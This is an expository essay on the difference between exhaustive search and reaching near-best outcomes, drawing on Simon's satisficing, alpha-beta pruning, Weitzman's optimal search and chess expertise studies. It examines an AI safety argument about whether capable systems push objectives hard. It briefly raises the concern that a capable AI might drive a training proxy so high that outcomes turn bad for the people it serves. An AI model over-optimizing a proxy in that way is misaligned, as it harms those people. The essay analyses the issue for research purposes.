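# Two Senses of Maximizing: Searching Exhaustively and Reaching the Best Outcome

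## Two meanings of maximizing, and the inference that confuses them

In economics, psychology and computer science, to maximize is to choose what ranks highest on an objective. An objective is the quantity used to rank outcomes, such as a firm's profit, the length of a delivery route or the chance of winning a game. "Maximizing" can refer to a way of choosing, in which someone looks at every option before settling on one, or to getting results at or near the best that the objective allows. The two often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but one can occur without the other. The difference bears on an argument in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) about how capable machines will choose, based on how capable people choose.

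In a simultaneous exhibition, a chess master walks from board to board and plays many amateurs at once. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist behind much of this subject's vocabulary, noted in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that masters usually win such games while spending only a few seconds on each move. Suppose a master has thirty-five legal moves in one position, considers three of them, looks a little way ahead and plays one. Suppose too that a perfect player, able to see every line to its end, would rank that move second, just behind the best. Did the master maximize?

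The master did not maximize in the sense of searching exhaustively. Exhaustive search means examining every available option, or every line of play to a given depth, before choosing, and the master never looked at thirty-two of the moves. This was selective search, which examines only the options that knowledge or a rule picks out. It is more accurate to say that the master maximized the outcome. Outcome maximization means reliably reaching results near the top of what is attainable on an objective, by whatever procedure. The definition requires reliability because a beginner who moves at random will also sometimes play the second-best move. The exhibition by itself cannot establish outcome maximization either, because beating amateurs shows only that the master's moves were better than theirs, not that they were close to the best on the board.

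### Four questions in one word

Asking whether someone maximized can involve any of four questions, namely how many options they examined, what made them stop, how good the result was, and which objective it was judged against. Psychologists who study maximizing as a personality trait have made part of this distinction by separating wanting the best from searching widely for it.

People most often confuse the number of options searched with the reason for stopping, because they call both satisficing. To satisfice is to take the first option found that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level, and then stop. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture in economics, treated search and satisficing as separate concepts. Rules of thumb steer the search towards promising regions, so that a problem solver visits only a tiny part of the possibilities, and the aspiration level ends the search. Simon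 had described chess experts this way in 1976, drawing on work that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began. Experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. A separate finding was that they form a standard for the position and stop searching when a move meets it.

Satisficing and selective search can each occur without the other. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes someone selling a house who receives offers one at a time and regards $15,000 as acceptable. A seller who takes the first offer above that price satisfices but does not search selectively, because the seller considers every offer in the order it arrives. Suppose instead that a chess player thinks of four candidate moves, analyses all four with equal care and plays the best one. That player searches selectively but does not satisfice, because finding a good enough move would not have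 ended the analysis early.

In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) divide simple decision procedures into three parts: a search rule, a stopping rule, and a decision rule that picks an option from those found. In the experiments they review, people generally take the best option they have seen, which is often not the best one available. So a person can be strict about quality when choosing from a small set and never learn what other options there were.

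Simon's 1955 model makes the same distinctions. It separates the options available to a person from the smaller set the person considers. When nothing in the smaller set is good enough, the person can lower the aspiration level or consider more options, and Simon called people who tend to do the second more persistent. Two people may be equally willing to settle for "good enough" and still differ greatly in how much they search.

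The quality of the result depends on more than either of these. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. This is pure satisficing, and the player loses nothing by it, because no result in chess is better than a win. House prices have no such upper limit. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both meet the seller's $15,000 minimum, but the seller would rather have the second, so how well the seller does depends on where the minimum is set.

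In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. On any day, it equals the average amount the seller can expect from refusing that day's offer and choosing well from the next day on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On day three the seller must take the offer, which averages $15,000, so on day two the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. Half of day-two offers are above that price, and they average $17,500. The other half of the time, the seller waits and gets an average of $15,000. A seller who reaches day two can therefore expect $16,250 on average, which is the acceptance price for day one. This plan brings in about $16,950 on average, and no other plan does better without knowing the offers in advance. The seller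 therefore maximizes the expected price by taking the first good-enough offer.

Simon did not think real sellers could make this calculation, since they rarely know the probabilities. They start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers they receive. Aspiration levels tend to rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. But Simon conceded in his Nobel lecture that in the long run such adjustment might even amount to optimal choice, once the cost of searching is included.

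A person can maximize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective they care about, while doing only moderately well on the objective itself. In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the aims of the recreation programme, but they continually quarrelled over how to divide money between physical upkeep and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have spent on each until an extra dollar did equal good in both. Simon recalled that they could not do this because nobody could measure the good an extra dollar did. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult help. Either of them could have pursued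 one of these subgoals as far as the budget allowed without getting close to the best overall programme.

The same gap appears in formal work. Simon and three colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's production level, and they assumed a quadratic cost curve to make the problem solvable. The rule "maximizes" for that simplified factory because it gives the exact optimum, but Simon said it gives at best a satisfactory answer for the real one.

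If one sets stopping and objectives aside, the breadth of search and the quality of the result combine in four ways:

| | Result near the top | Middling result |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide search** | A computer lists all 181,440 round trips through ten cities and takes the shortest. | A chess novice considers every legal move, misjudges the positions that follow and plays a mediocre one. |
| **Narrow search** | A chess master considers three moves and plays one almost as good as the best. | A tired traveller books the first hotel with a free room. |

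Listing every option soon becomes impossible as problems grow. With twenty cities there are about 6 × 10^16 round trips, and a computer checking a billion a second would need nearly two years. With twenty-five cities it would need almost ten million years. The problem is worse in chess, where Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. In a trial with two middle-game positions, he found that a sensible procedure left fewer than 100 lines to examine. No player, human or machine, can search chess exhaustively to the end of the game, so good play has to rely on some other method.

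### Where the distinction comes from

In 1955, Simon criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option and its consequences, can rank them all on one scale, and computes which is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, and proposed a simpler scheme in which an outcome is either satisfactory or not. Artinger and colleagues trace the scheme's name, "satisficing," to his 1956 follow-up paper, which showed how an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by using a well-adapted rule of this kind. They add that the word later came to cover any way of deciding that does not optimize. This looser use causes a lot of confusion, because it leads people to conclude that someone who looked at only a few options settled for less, without any evidence about the result.

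Economists had a defence against the complaint that nobody thinks like economic man. The best-known version is in a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman. He argued that one could predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that the player knows the mathematical formulas for the best paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates almost instantly. No player does this, but Friedman held that the predictions would still succeed, because someone who could not somehow reach essentially the same result would not be an expert. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they calculated the most profitable course, because those that stray too far from it lose money and eventually close. On this view, how a businessman says he sets prices does not count for or against the theory.

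Friedman's argument concerns only outcome maximization, and he deliberately leaves the procedure open. The argument also doesn't show that outcomes are close to the best possible. An expert billiards player is better than most other players but still misses. Competition shows only that experts' shots beat the available alternatives.

In 1976 Simon named the two ways of judging a decision. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to the chooser's goals, given the circumstances. His example was finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, a problem with one right answer regardless of who finds it or how. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so judging it requires looking at the process. Simon used the same contrast in the title of a 1978 paper, *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*.

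Outcome maximization is close to substantive rationality, except that it requires only results near the top. Exhaustive search is one procedure among many, so it is not the same as procedural rationality, and it is hopeless on a large problem. Simon argued that for a salesman planning a long tour of cities, a useful theory of rationality is a theory of efficient ways to find good routes.

Simon also answered Friedman's defence by looking at what people choose, as well as how they choose. In one kind of experiment, a subject sees a random sequence of two symbols, 70% of them X and 30% O, and earns a reward for each correct guess about the next one. Guessing X every time is right 70% of the time, but the only people Simon knew of who did this were some expert game theorists who had been subjects at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Other subjects look for patterns and end up guessing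 X on about 70% of the trials, which makes them right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Simon concluded from such evidence that people do not even behave as if they had done the calculations. This conclusion fits the experiments well, but it applies less surely to Friedman's billiard player, because that example depended on an expert's skill and most of the subjects had no special skill at the task. The game theorists got the best available result by following the simplest possible rule, and did better than the subjects who worked harder to find patterns.

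### Extreme compared with what?

The guessing game also shows why "extreme" needs a standard of comparison. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin will be right half the time. The typical subject is right 58% of the time, which is better than the coin, about as good as other people, and two fifths of the way from the coin's score to the best attainable score. A game theorist who always guesses X is extreme by any of these measures.

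In most tasks the measures give different results. A chess master's play is extremely good compared with random moves and very good compared with other people's. It is much harder to measure how far it falls short of the optimum, because that requires a judge stronger than the master. As late as 1976, Simon wrote that any Class A player, a strong amateur, played far better than every existing chess program. Programs have since overtaken all human players, so researchers can now use them to estimate the shortfall, though not perfectly.

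### The inference

Developers usually have to train an AI system on a proxy. Many researchers worry that a very capable system would drive the proxy so high that the results became bad for the people it was meant to serve. One reply starts from the research on human experts, and in its barest form it goes like this:

1. Highly capable people, such as chess masters, search selectively. They examine a small part of what is open to them and stop at something good enough.
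2. Someone who chooses in this way does not push an objective hard.
3. So people can be highly capable without pushing objectives hard.
4. What high capability does not require of people, it does not require of AI systems.
5. So a highly capable AI system need not push its objective hard.

"Pushing hard" could mean examining a great many options or getting results near the top of the objective, judged against chance, other people or the true optimum. The first premise describes a search, but the worry about proxies concerns results.

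## What mathematics says about search, stopping and results

The second premise of this argument, that someone who searches selectively and stops early does not push an objective hard, is partly a mathematical claim. It cannot assume that skipping options always makes the result worse. For some problems, a search that skips nearly every option provably returns the same answer as a complete search. For others, stopping early is the best available plan.

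### The same answer from fewer positions

Many chess programs choose a move by looking a fixed number of moves ahead and scoring the position at the end of each line. They then work backwards, assuming that each side will play its best move. Programmers call this procedure minimax, because one player tries to maximize the score and the other to minimize it. Alpha-beta pruning gets the minimax answer without scoring every end position.

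Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine end positions from 0 to 10, with higher scores better for White.

1. The program scores the three replies to A and gets 6, 4 and 7. Black would choose the reply that leads to 4, so A is worth 4 to White.
2. The first reply to B scores 2. Since Black could choose that reply, B is worth at most 2. White already has something better in A, so the program skips the other two replies.
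3. The first reply to C scores 3. C is worth at most 3, and the program again skips the other two replies.

White plays A. The program scored five of the nine positions, and no scores for the other four could have changed the choice. Once it found one reply that made B worse than A, it satisficed and did not look for a stronger reply, and the final answer was still exactly right.

The number of positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines them. Suppose the skipped positions score 5 and 9 after B, and 6 and 8 after C. A program that starts with B and C, and always leaves Black's best reply until last, has to score all nine positions. It still finds that A is the best move, with a score of 4.

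The five positions in the well-ordered search make up two proofs. The three replies to A prove that White can get at least 4. One reply to each of A, B and C is enough to prove that Black can stop White from getting more than 4. The reply to A that scores 4 is used in both proofs, so the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 positions.

The same reasoning works on longer lines. To prove that White can reach a certain score, a program needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it must check all of Black's replies. To prove that White can get no more, it must check all of White's moves, but it needs only one good reply to each. If every position has b moves and every line is d moves long, where d is even, the two proofs together need 2 × b^(d/2) − 1 end positions. The Chessprogramming wiki credits this count to Michael Levin in 1961. In *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, Knuth and Moore (1975)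 proved that the procedure always returns the minimax value and that no other method can find it by examining fewer end positions in a tree of this regular shape.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves. To look four moves ahead, two by each side, a full search scores 35^4 = 1,500,625 end positions. Pruning with perfectly ordered moves returns the same value after scoring 2 × 35^2 − 1 = 2,449 of them, about one in 613. Looking eight moves ahead with this pruning means scoring about three million end positions, twice as many as the full search scores for four.

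Perfect ordering means trying the best move first in every position, but a program that knew the best moves would not need to search. *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm* (Baudet, 1977) analyzes the case where good and bad end positions are scattered at random. With perfect ordering, the number of end positions examined grows with each extra move as if each position had √b moves instead of b, or about six in chess. With random scattering, this effective number of moves grows in proportion to b/ln b, much faster than √b when b is large.

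Real programs come close to perfect ordering. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello on 20 positions each. The programs searched one move deep, then two, then three, and each time began with the best move from the previous round. At positions where one good enough move would end the examination, the first move tried was good enough more than 90% of the time if the programs had already searched deeply there. Near the ends of the lines, where the programs had only rules of thumb, the figure was about 90% in chess and checkers and 75% in Othello. Earlier researchers had reported that four chess programs examined between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum number of positions. So by using a quick search to order the moves for a slower one, a program can get most of the possible saving without a master's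 knowledge of chess.

Linear programming, the method for solving problems like Simon's cheapest diet, offers a similar guarantee. With 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, some cheapest diet will contain at most nine foods, but there are about 160 billion ways to choose nine foods from 77. The simplex method starts with a diet that meets the requirements, keeps swapping one food for another to lower the cost, and stops when no swap helps. Because costs and nutrients rise in proportion to quantities, a diet that no single swap can improve is the cheapest possible. On a problem this size, the method usually needs a few dozen steps at most.

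These guarantees cover only the problem as stated. Alpha-beta pruning returns the same value as a full search to the same depth, so if the program scores the end positions badly, both searches will choose the same bad move.

Chess masters cannot be relying on this kind of proof. In a regular tree with 35 moves at every position, any method must examine at least 2,449 end positions to be certain of the value four moves ahead, while Simon's experts seldom considered as many as 100 branches. Real games are less regular, and different move orders often lead to the same position. Plaat and colleagues found that recognizing these repeats cut the minimum by a factor of four in chess searches nine moves deep. Even a saving that large would leave about 600 positions. When masters ignore a move, they judge it bad without proof, so the quality of their play depends on how good their judgement is.

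### Better candidates or more of them

A simple model shows how much such judgement could help. A novice and an expert face the same decision. Each thinks of some options, judges them without error and picks the best. They differ only in candidate generation, the step of thinking of options before evaluating them. The quality of the novice's options follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expert's options vary just as much but have a mean of 2, so the expert's average option is better than about 98% of the novice's.

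If the novice thinks of 100 options, the best of them has an average quality of 2.51. If the expert thinks of only three, the best averages 2.85. The novice would need about 270 options to do as well, and the gap widens as the expert considers more:

| Options the expert considers | Average quality of the best | Options the novice needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | about 27 |
| 3 | 2.85 | about 270 |
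| 10 | 3.54 | about 3,000 |

The expert's advantage comes from having better ideas, not from considering fewer options. A novice who considered three options, as the expert does, would average only 0.85.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison is sensitive to them. If the novice's ideas varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the best of 100 would average 3.01 and the novice would do better. The result also depends on the assumption that both judge without error, because errors are more likely to affect the choice when there are more options. Still, the model shows that someone who examines three options can get better results than someone who examines a hundred, even when both judge options equally well.

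*Two Faces of Search*, a paper on decision making in organizations, similarly separates generating alternatives from evaluating them. According to the paper, formal models of learning had long included the need for people to construct their own options, but had largely left out the errors people make in evaluating them.

One can also express the two results as amounts of optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring optimization by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A fraction of one half counts as one bit of optimization, and each further halving adds another bit, so a one-in-a-million result counts as about 20 bits. For a fraction f, the number of bits is log2(1/f).

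If we take the novice's ideas as the range of possible outcomes, about one idea in 165 reaches 2.51, so the novice's result counts as 7.4 bits of optimization. About one in 450 reaches 2.85, so the expert's result counts as 8.8 bits. A single average idea from the expert counts as 5.5 bits. Most of the expert's optimization therefore happens before the expert compares any options, perhaps during years of training.

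Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure ignores the number of trials. One later separated "power", which an observer can see from the results alone, from "effort", which depends on how the searcher works. In the discussion of another post, *how to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure replied that it implicitly includes the resources a search uses, since a system that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing. That is true of a system that never finishes, but the measure leaves out the effort of one that does, because a result of 8.8 bits counts the same whether the search tried three options or 270.

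The number of bits also depends on what a result is compared with. The best of three counts as only 2.3 bits when judged against the expert's own ideas. The measure does not show how close a result is to the optimum. A result of 8.8 bits is the best possible in a problem with 450 outcomes, but may be far from the best in one with billions.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. They compared methods that each examine the same number of different options, and they gave every possible assignment of values to options equal weight. Under those conditions, a method that always moves towards better options does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

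Suppose each of three boxes may or may not hold a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A searcher who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. This is true whichever two boxes the searcher opens, even if the contents of the first guide the choice of the second, because what is in one box gives no information about what is in another.

Real problems have structure. In chess, a move that loses the queen for nothing is usually bad, and a player who knows this can skip such moves. But Wolpert and Macready stress that structure helps only if the searcher knows what it is and uses a method that fits it. Years of research on delivery routes, for example, have produced methods suited to the kinds of routes people want to plan. The theorems do not cover methods that use partial solutions to rule out whole groups of options, and alpha-beta pruning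 works in much the same way. But the theorems do rule out the idea that selective search is good in itself. The expert's mean of 2 reflects knowledge of a particular kind of problem and could fall to 0 on an unfamiliar kind.

### When stopping early is the best plan

The searchers so far examined a set number of options and took the best. Simon's house seller, who had to sell by the third day, did best by satisficing instead. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1979) worked out the best policy when there is no deadline but examining each option costs something.

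Suppose a searcher already holds an option worth z and can examine another at a cost of c. The new option has an unknown value, X. If X turns out to be below z, the searcher keeps the old option and has lost only the cost of looking. If X is above z, the searcher gains the difference. The average gain is E[(X − z)+], where E stands for the average and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Another look is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds c. The searcher should be indifferent when the two are equal:

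c = E[(X − z)+]

The z that solves this equation is the option's reservation value, which the searcher uses to decide when to stop. Suppose there is an endless supply of options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The chance that a new one beats z is 1 − z, and when it does, it is better by (1 − z)/2 on average. So c = (1 − z)²/2, which gives z = 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.02 per look, the searcher should accept the first option worth at least 0.80. One option in five is that good, so the search takes five looks on average.

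If each look costs a hundredth as much, 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the search takes 50 looks on average. The table compares this policy with one that keeps the aspiration level at 0.80 whatever the cost.

| Cost per look | Threshold set by cost | Average number of looks | Average result | Result minus search costs | Result minus search costs if the threshold stays at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
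| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

At a search cost of 0.02, both searchers take the first option above 0.80, so an observer could not tell them apart. They differ only when the cost changes. As it falls, the searcher with the cost-derived threshold raises that threshold and gets results that approach the best possible, while the searcher with the fixed threshold continues to accept results that average 0.90.

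The difference is larger when the objective has no upper limit. If options follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a search cost of 0.0085 gives a threshold of 2. Lowering the cost to 0.00038 raises the threshold to 3, and it keeps rising as the cost falls further. As the cost goes from high to near zero, someone who satisfices in this way goes from pushing the objective only moderately hard to pushing it very hard.

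Weitzman's main result concerns options that differ from one another. He imagined closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and range of possible rewards. The best policy is to calculate a reservation value for each box separately, open the boxes in order from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and stop when the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

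The resulting order can be surprising. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, has a higher average reward and is much less risky. Without the delays and interest payments that Weitzman included, alpha's reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140, so the company should try omega first. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. Weitzman's full version gives the same order, with a smaller margin.

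*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar case in terms of what the searcher learns from the first box about what to do next. In the company's case, if it starts with alpha, it should go on to develop omega whatever happens. If it starts with omega and succeeds, it can save the cost of developing alpha. Omega succeeds one time in five, and the best policy then leaves alpha unexamined, even though alpha is one of only two options and has the higher average reward.

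Analytis, Kothiyal and Katsikopoulos (2014), in *Multi-attribute utility models as cognitive search engines*, used real data to study the order of search and the stopping rule together. Their 12 data sets included beers, wines, computer processors and crop yields, all with quality scaled from 0 to 1. A simulated chooser estimated each option's quality from its known features, examined the options from the highest estimate down, and stopped when another look was not worth its cost. When each look cost 1/8, choosers who weighed all the features scored 0.61 on average, and those who used a single feature scored 0.56. At a cost of 1/1024, both scored 0.91. Good initial estimates mattered less at low search costs because choosers with poorer estimates could make up for them by examining more options.

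Weitzman warned that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. The searcher must know each box's range of rewards in advance, be able to return to any earlier box, and open one box at a time. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values remain the right guide for many searchers who are still learning what rewards to expect. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that letting the searcher take a box without opening it can change both the best order and the best stopping point. These details affect how someone should search, but under any of them, lowering the cost of another look that could bring an improvement can only strengthen the case for taking it.

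### Satisficing in a larger plan

A person may also set a low standard in one task to do better overall. In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz distinguished the local optimum, the best result in one part of life, from the global optimum, the best life as a whole. People who want their whole lives to go well will often satisfice in small matters, because time spent on one goal leaves less for others. Schmidtz's examples include buying toothpaste. Someone who cares little about the difference between an adequate brand and the best one has good reason to buy the first adequate brand they find.

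Schmidtz rejected the argument, which an economist might make, that this shopper is really optimizing once search costs are included. To work out when further search is no longer worthwhile, the shopper would have to know the chances of finding a better brand, and collecting that information may take more effort than the toothpaste is worth. A satisficer stops because the option is good enough, without calculating whether to go on. By this standard, Weitzman's searcher is a subtle kind of optimizer who only looks like a satisficer. Weitzman's searcher and a satisficer can stop at the same option, but for different reasons, and they need different information.

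Schmidtz thought satisficing made most sense when people know exactly what they want. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told him that, before looking for a house, he had listed the features he wanted and resolved to take the first house with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, and he bought it. But Schmidtz also allowed people to revise their standards. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide that the original standard was too pessimistic and keep looking with a higher one. This buyer behaves more like someone who derives a threshold from the cost of searching than someone with a fixed threshold.

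It is also hard to tell how much people want from the fact that they satisfice. Schmidtz gave the example of someone who aims to be a millionaire by the age of thirty. That person may stop after reaching the million, which would make them a satisficer with a far from moderate standard. It is just as hard to infer a person's larger aims from one small decision. A shopper who takes the first tube of toothpaste may be saving time for a career they pursue relentlessly.

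In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) quantified a similar idea to explain why people often seem to decide after bringing only one or two possibilities to mind. In one earlier experiment, for instance, researchers asked people to predict a cake's total baking time when it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best statistical prediction, but individual answers varied as though each person had thought of just a few cakes.

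In their model, someone has to choose between two options, such as driving to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. Given everything the person knows, the better option has a probability p of being right. The person does not calculate p, but imagines a few possible traffic situations and picks the option that is faster in most of them. Each imagined situation, or sample, favours the better option with probability p. If p is 0.7, a person who uses one sample is right 58% of the time, the same rate as the typical subject in Simon's guessing game, while someone who always chooses the better option is right 70% of the time.

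Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Tossing a coin gives the right answer half the time. One sample raises this to 67%, five raise it to 71%, and unlimited samples raise it to only 75%. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the improvement that sampling can bring.

Each sample also takes time that the person could spend on the next decision. Suppose it takes one second to imagine a situation and five seconds to act, and a right answer earns a point while a wrong one loses a point. In ten minutes, someone who uses one sample per decision can make 100 decisions and will finish about 33 points ahead on average. Someone who uses five samples is right more often but makes only 60 decisions and finishes about 26 points ahead. With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

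This advantage disappears if there is no next decision to save time for. When someone has hours to make a single important choice, the extra samples are worth taking. In this model too, the best number of samples rises as each one takes less time, with no limit if they take no time at all. Deciding from very few samples is reasonable in the model under some conditions, but that is not evidence that people use so few because they have weighed the time against the benefit.

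### Which case experts are in

A spectator at the simultaneous exhibition cannot tell how good the master's three candidate moves were, or why the master stopped at three. The master may have stopped because more thought would have gained little, or because the chosen move met a standard that would have been the same with an hour to think.

Mathematics cannot settle this either, because the facts in question are assumptions in every model here. These include the expert's mean of 2, the effort of looking and the time it takes to imagine a traffic jam. Researchers have to study experts at work to find out how good real experts' candidates are, and whether experts raise their standards when thinking takes less effort.

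## Think-aloud studies and fitted models: how much experts search

In 1946, Adriaan de Groot published the best-known study of experts at work. Each player looked at an unfamiliar chess position and chose a move as in a tournament game, thinking aloud and without touching the pieces. A researcher can use a written record of such a session to count how many first moves the player considered, how many positions they imagined, and how many moves ahead they looked, counting each side's moves separately.

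De Groot got most of his results from a single middle-game position in which White has a winning capture. Gobet (1998) compiled the figures in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*. On average, five world-class grandmasters considered 4.2 first moves and mentioned 35 positions, and their longest lines ran to 6.8 moves. Five lower-ranked players averaged 3.4 first moves and 31 positions, with longest lines of 6.6 moves. The grandmasters chose better moves and took about ten minutes, while the others took 13.

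De Groot concluded that grandmasters choose better moves because their knowledge shapes what they see in a position from the start, not because they search more. In a separate task, he showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to recall it, and the stronger players did far better. He wrote that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

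### A misquoted comparison

De Groot compared grandmasters with strong players, not with novices. Later writers have often cited him as showing that experts and novices search alike, but Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) pointed out in *Expert and "Novice" Problem Solving Strategies in Chess* that this misquotes him. Most of his strong players were what chess organizations now call candidate masters. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, put candidate masters about 600 points above the average player on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means an expected score of about 97% against that player.

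The psychologist Dennis Holding also objected that five players in each group were too few to reveal a difference. De Groot's figures support this objection, because the number of positions varied so much between players that the study could have missed a difference even if the true average for grandmasters was twice that for candidate masters.

Gobet's own study partly answered both objections. In 1986 he gave de Groot's position and instructions to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels, and allowed them up to 30 minutes. His masters were weaker than de Groot's grandmasters, but his weakest group was far below candidate master.

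| Level | Average Elo | First moves considered | Positions mentioned | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2317 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| Candidate masters | 2101 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
| Class A | 1903 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
| Class B | 1699 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

Average depth rose by about 0.6 moves for every 200 Elo points. The differences in the number of positions mentioned could easily have been due to chance, since one master mentioned 177 and one Class A player mentioned four.

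Masters and Class A players mentioned almost the same number of positions, but masters averaged about 18 for each first move they considered and Class A players about nine. Masters also tended to re-examine the same move several times in a row, while Class A players went back and forth between moves.

The longest line in the study, 23 moves, came from a Class A player. Gobet suggested that this player could not judge the positions along the way and had to continue until he reached an endgame simple enough to understand. A master can often stop sooner because the value of the position is already clear. A master who stops for this reason may have nothing more to learn by continuing, even though it looks like settling for a good enough move.

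Other evidence from this period was mixed. In one study of tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, masters examined 52 positions on average, while two stronger players, an international master and a grandmaster, examined only 23. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) describes a study that followed one Canadian player for nine years. He rose from about 1600 to 2300 Elo with no significant increase in how far he looked ahead.

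### Harder positions

One possible reason for such small differences is that the positions were too easy. Someone with enough chess knowledge can see that White is winning in de Groot's position by looking at most nine moves ahead, so a master has little reason to look further. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) therefore gave players complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper and faster and examined many more positions. Some of the strong masters' figures were ten times as high as those in earlier studies.

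Campitelli's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Only four players took part, and each had up to 30 minutes for each of three positions.

| Player | Positions mentioned, on average | Positions without repeats | Average depth | Longest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 370 | 182 | 13.8 | 39 |
| International master | 405 | 162 | 10.5 | 28 |
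| Candidate master | 153 | 97 | 7.4 | 21 |
| Class B player | 88 | 59 | 2.8 | 12 |

The Class B player's figures cover only two positions, because a technical fault spoiled the recording of the third. In the third position, the international master considered one first move and examined 456 positions that could follow from it. The grandmaster considered four first moves and examined 487. Both found the solution. A player can therefore ignore nearly every available move and still do a great deal of look-ahead search, imagining sequences of moves and replies before choosing.

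Campitelli suspected that de Groot's instructions had hidden some of this ability, since they let players choose a decent move without trying hard to find the best. For two of his positions, he told players that there was exactly one solution and that they had to find it. The new instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because the remaining position and its instructions both came from de Groot, and the two strongest players still mentioned 310 and 374 positions while thinking about it. Campitelli also asked players to name squares precisely, which may have made more of their thinking countable.

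Campitelli and Gobet concluded that strong players adapt their search to the task. They rely mainly on recognition when the position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when the position is difficult and they have time. The sample of four players is too small to establish how much grandmasters in general search, but it shows that some strong players can search far more than de Groot's counts suggested. Similarly, Russek et al. (2025) found that players in ordinary online games spend longer on a move when further calculation would help them more.

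In a larger study, *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) asked 22 players to think aloud about two positions. Six were grandmasters, five international masters, six candidate masters and five Class A players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the rest, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their results supported de Groot's overall view.

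The two conclusions are compatible, because strong players may search more than weaker ones and still get most of their strength from something else. Their faster search does not show what that is. As Gobet had pointed out, a player who recognizes good moves will also produce them faster, so theories based on recognition and theories based on calculation both predict faster search.

### Where the candidate moves come from

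Gobet's masters considered only about three of the legal moves in de Groot's position. The leading explanation of how those three come to mind is the chunking theory, which William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973. They argued that years of practice and study leave a player with a large store of chunks, or familiar groups of pieces. When players recognize a chunk, they also recall what usually works in such positions, including likely moves and plans.

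Memory experiments support part of this theory. Chase and Simon found that masters' advantage in recalling positions almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, which suggests that the advantage comes from knowledge of chess rather than a better memory in general. Later researchers found that a small advantage remains, as one would expect if a few familiar groups turn up by chance. Recognition is also fast. Researchers who tracked players' eyes as they chose a move found that within roughly the first second, experts were already more likely than weaker players to look at the squares that mattered.

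Nobody has counted a master's chunks directly. Simon and a colleague used a computer simulation of the memory task to estimate that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Later simulations gave estimates of 300,000 or more for a grandmaster.

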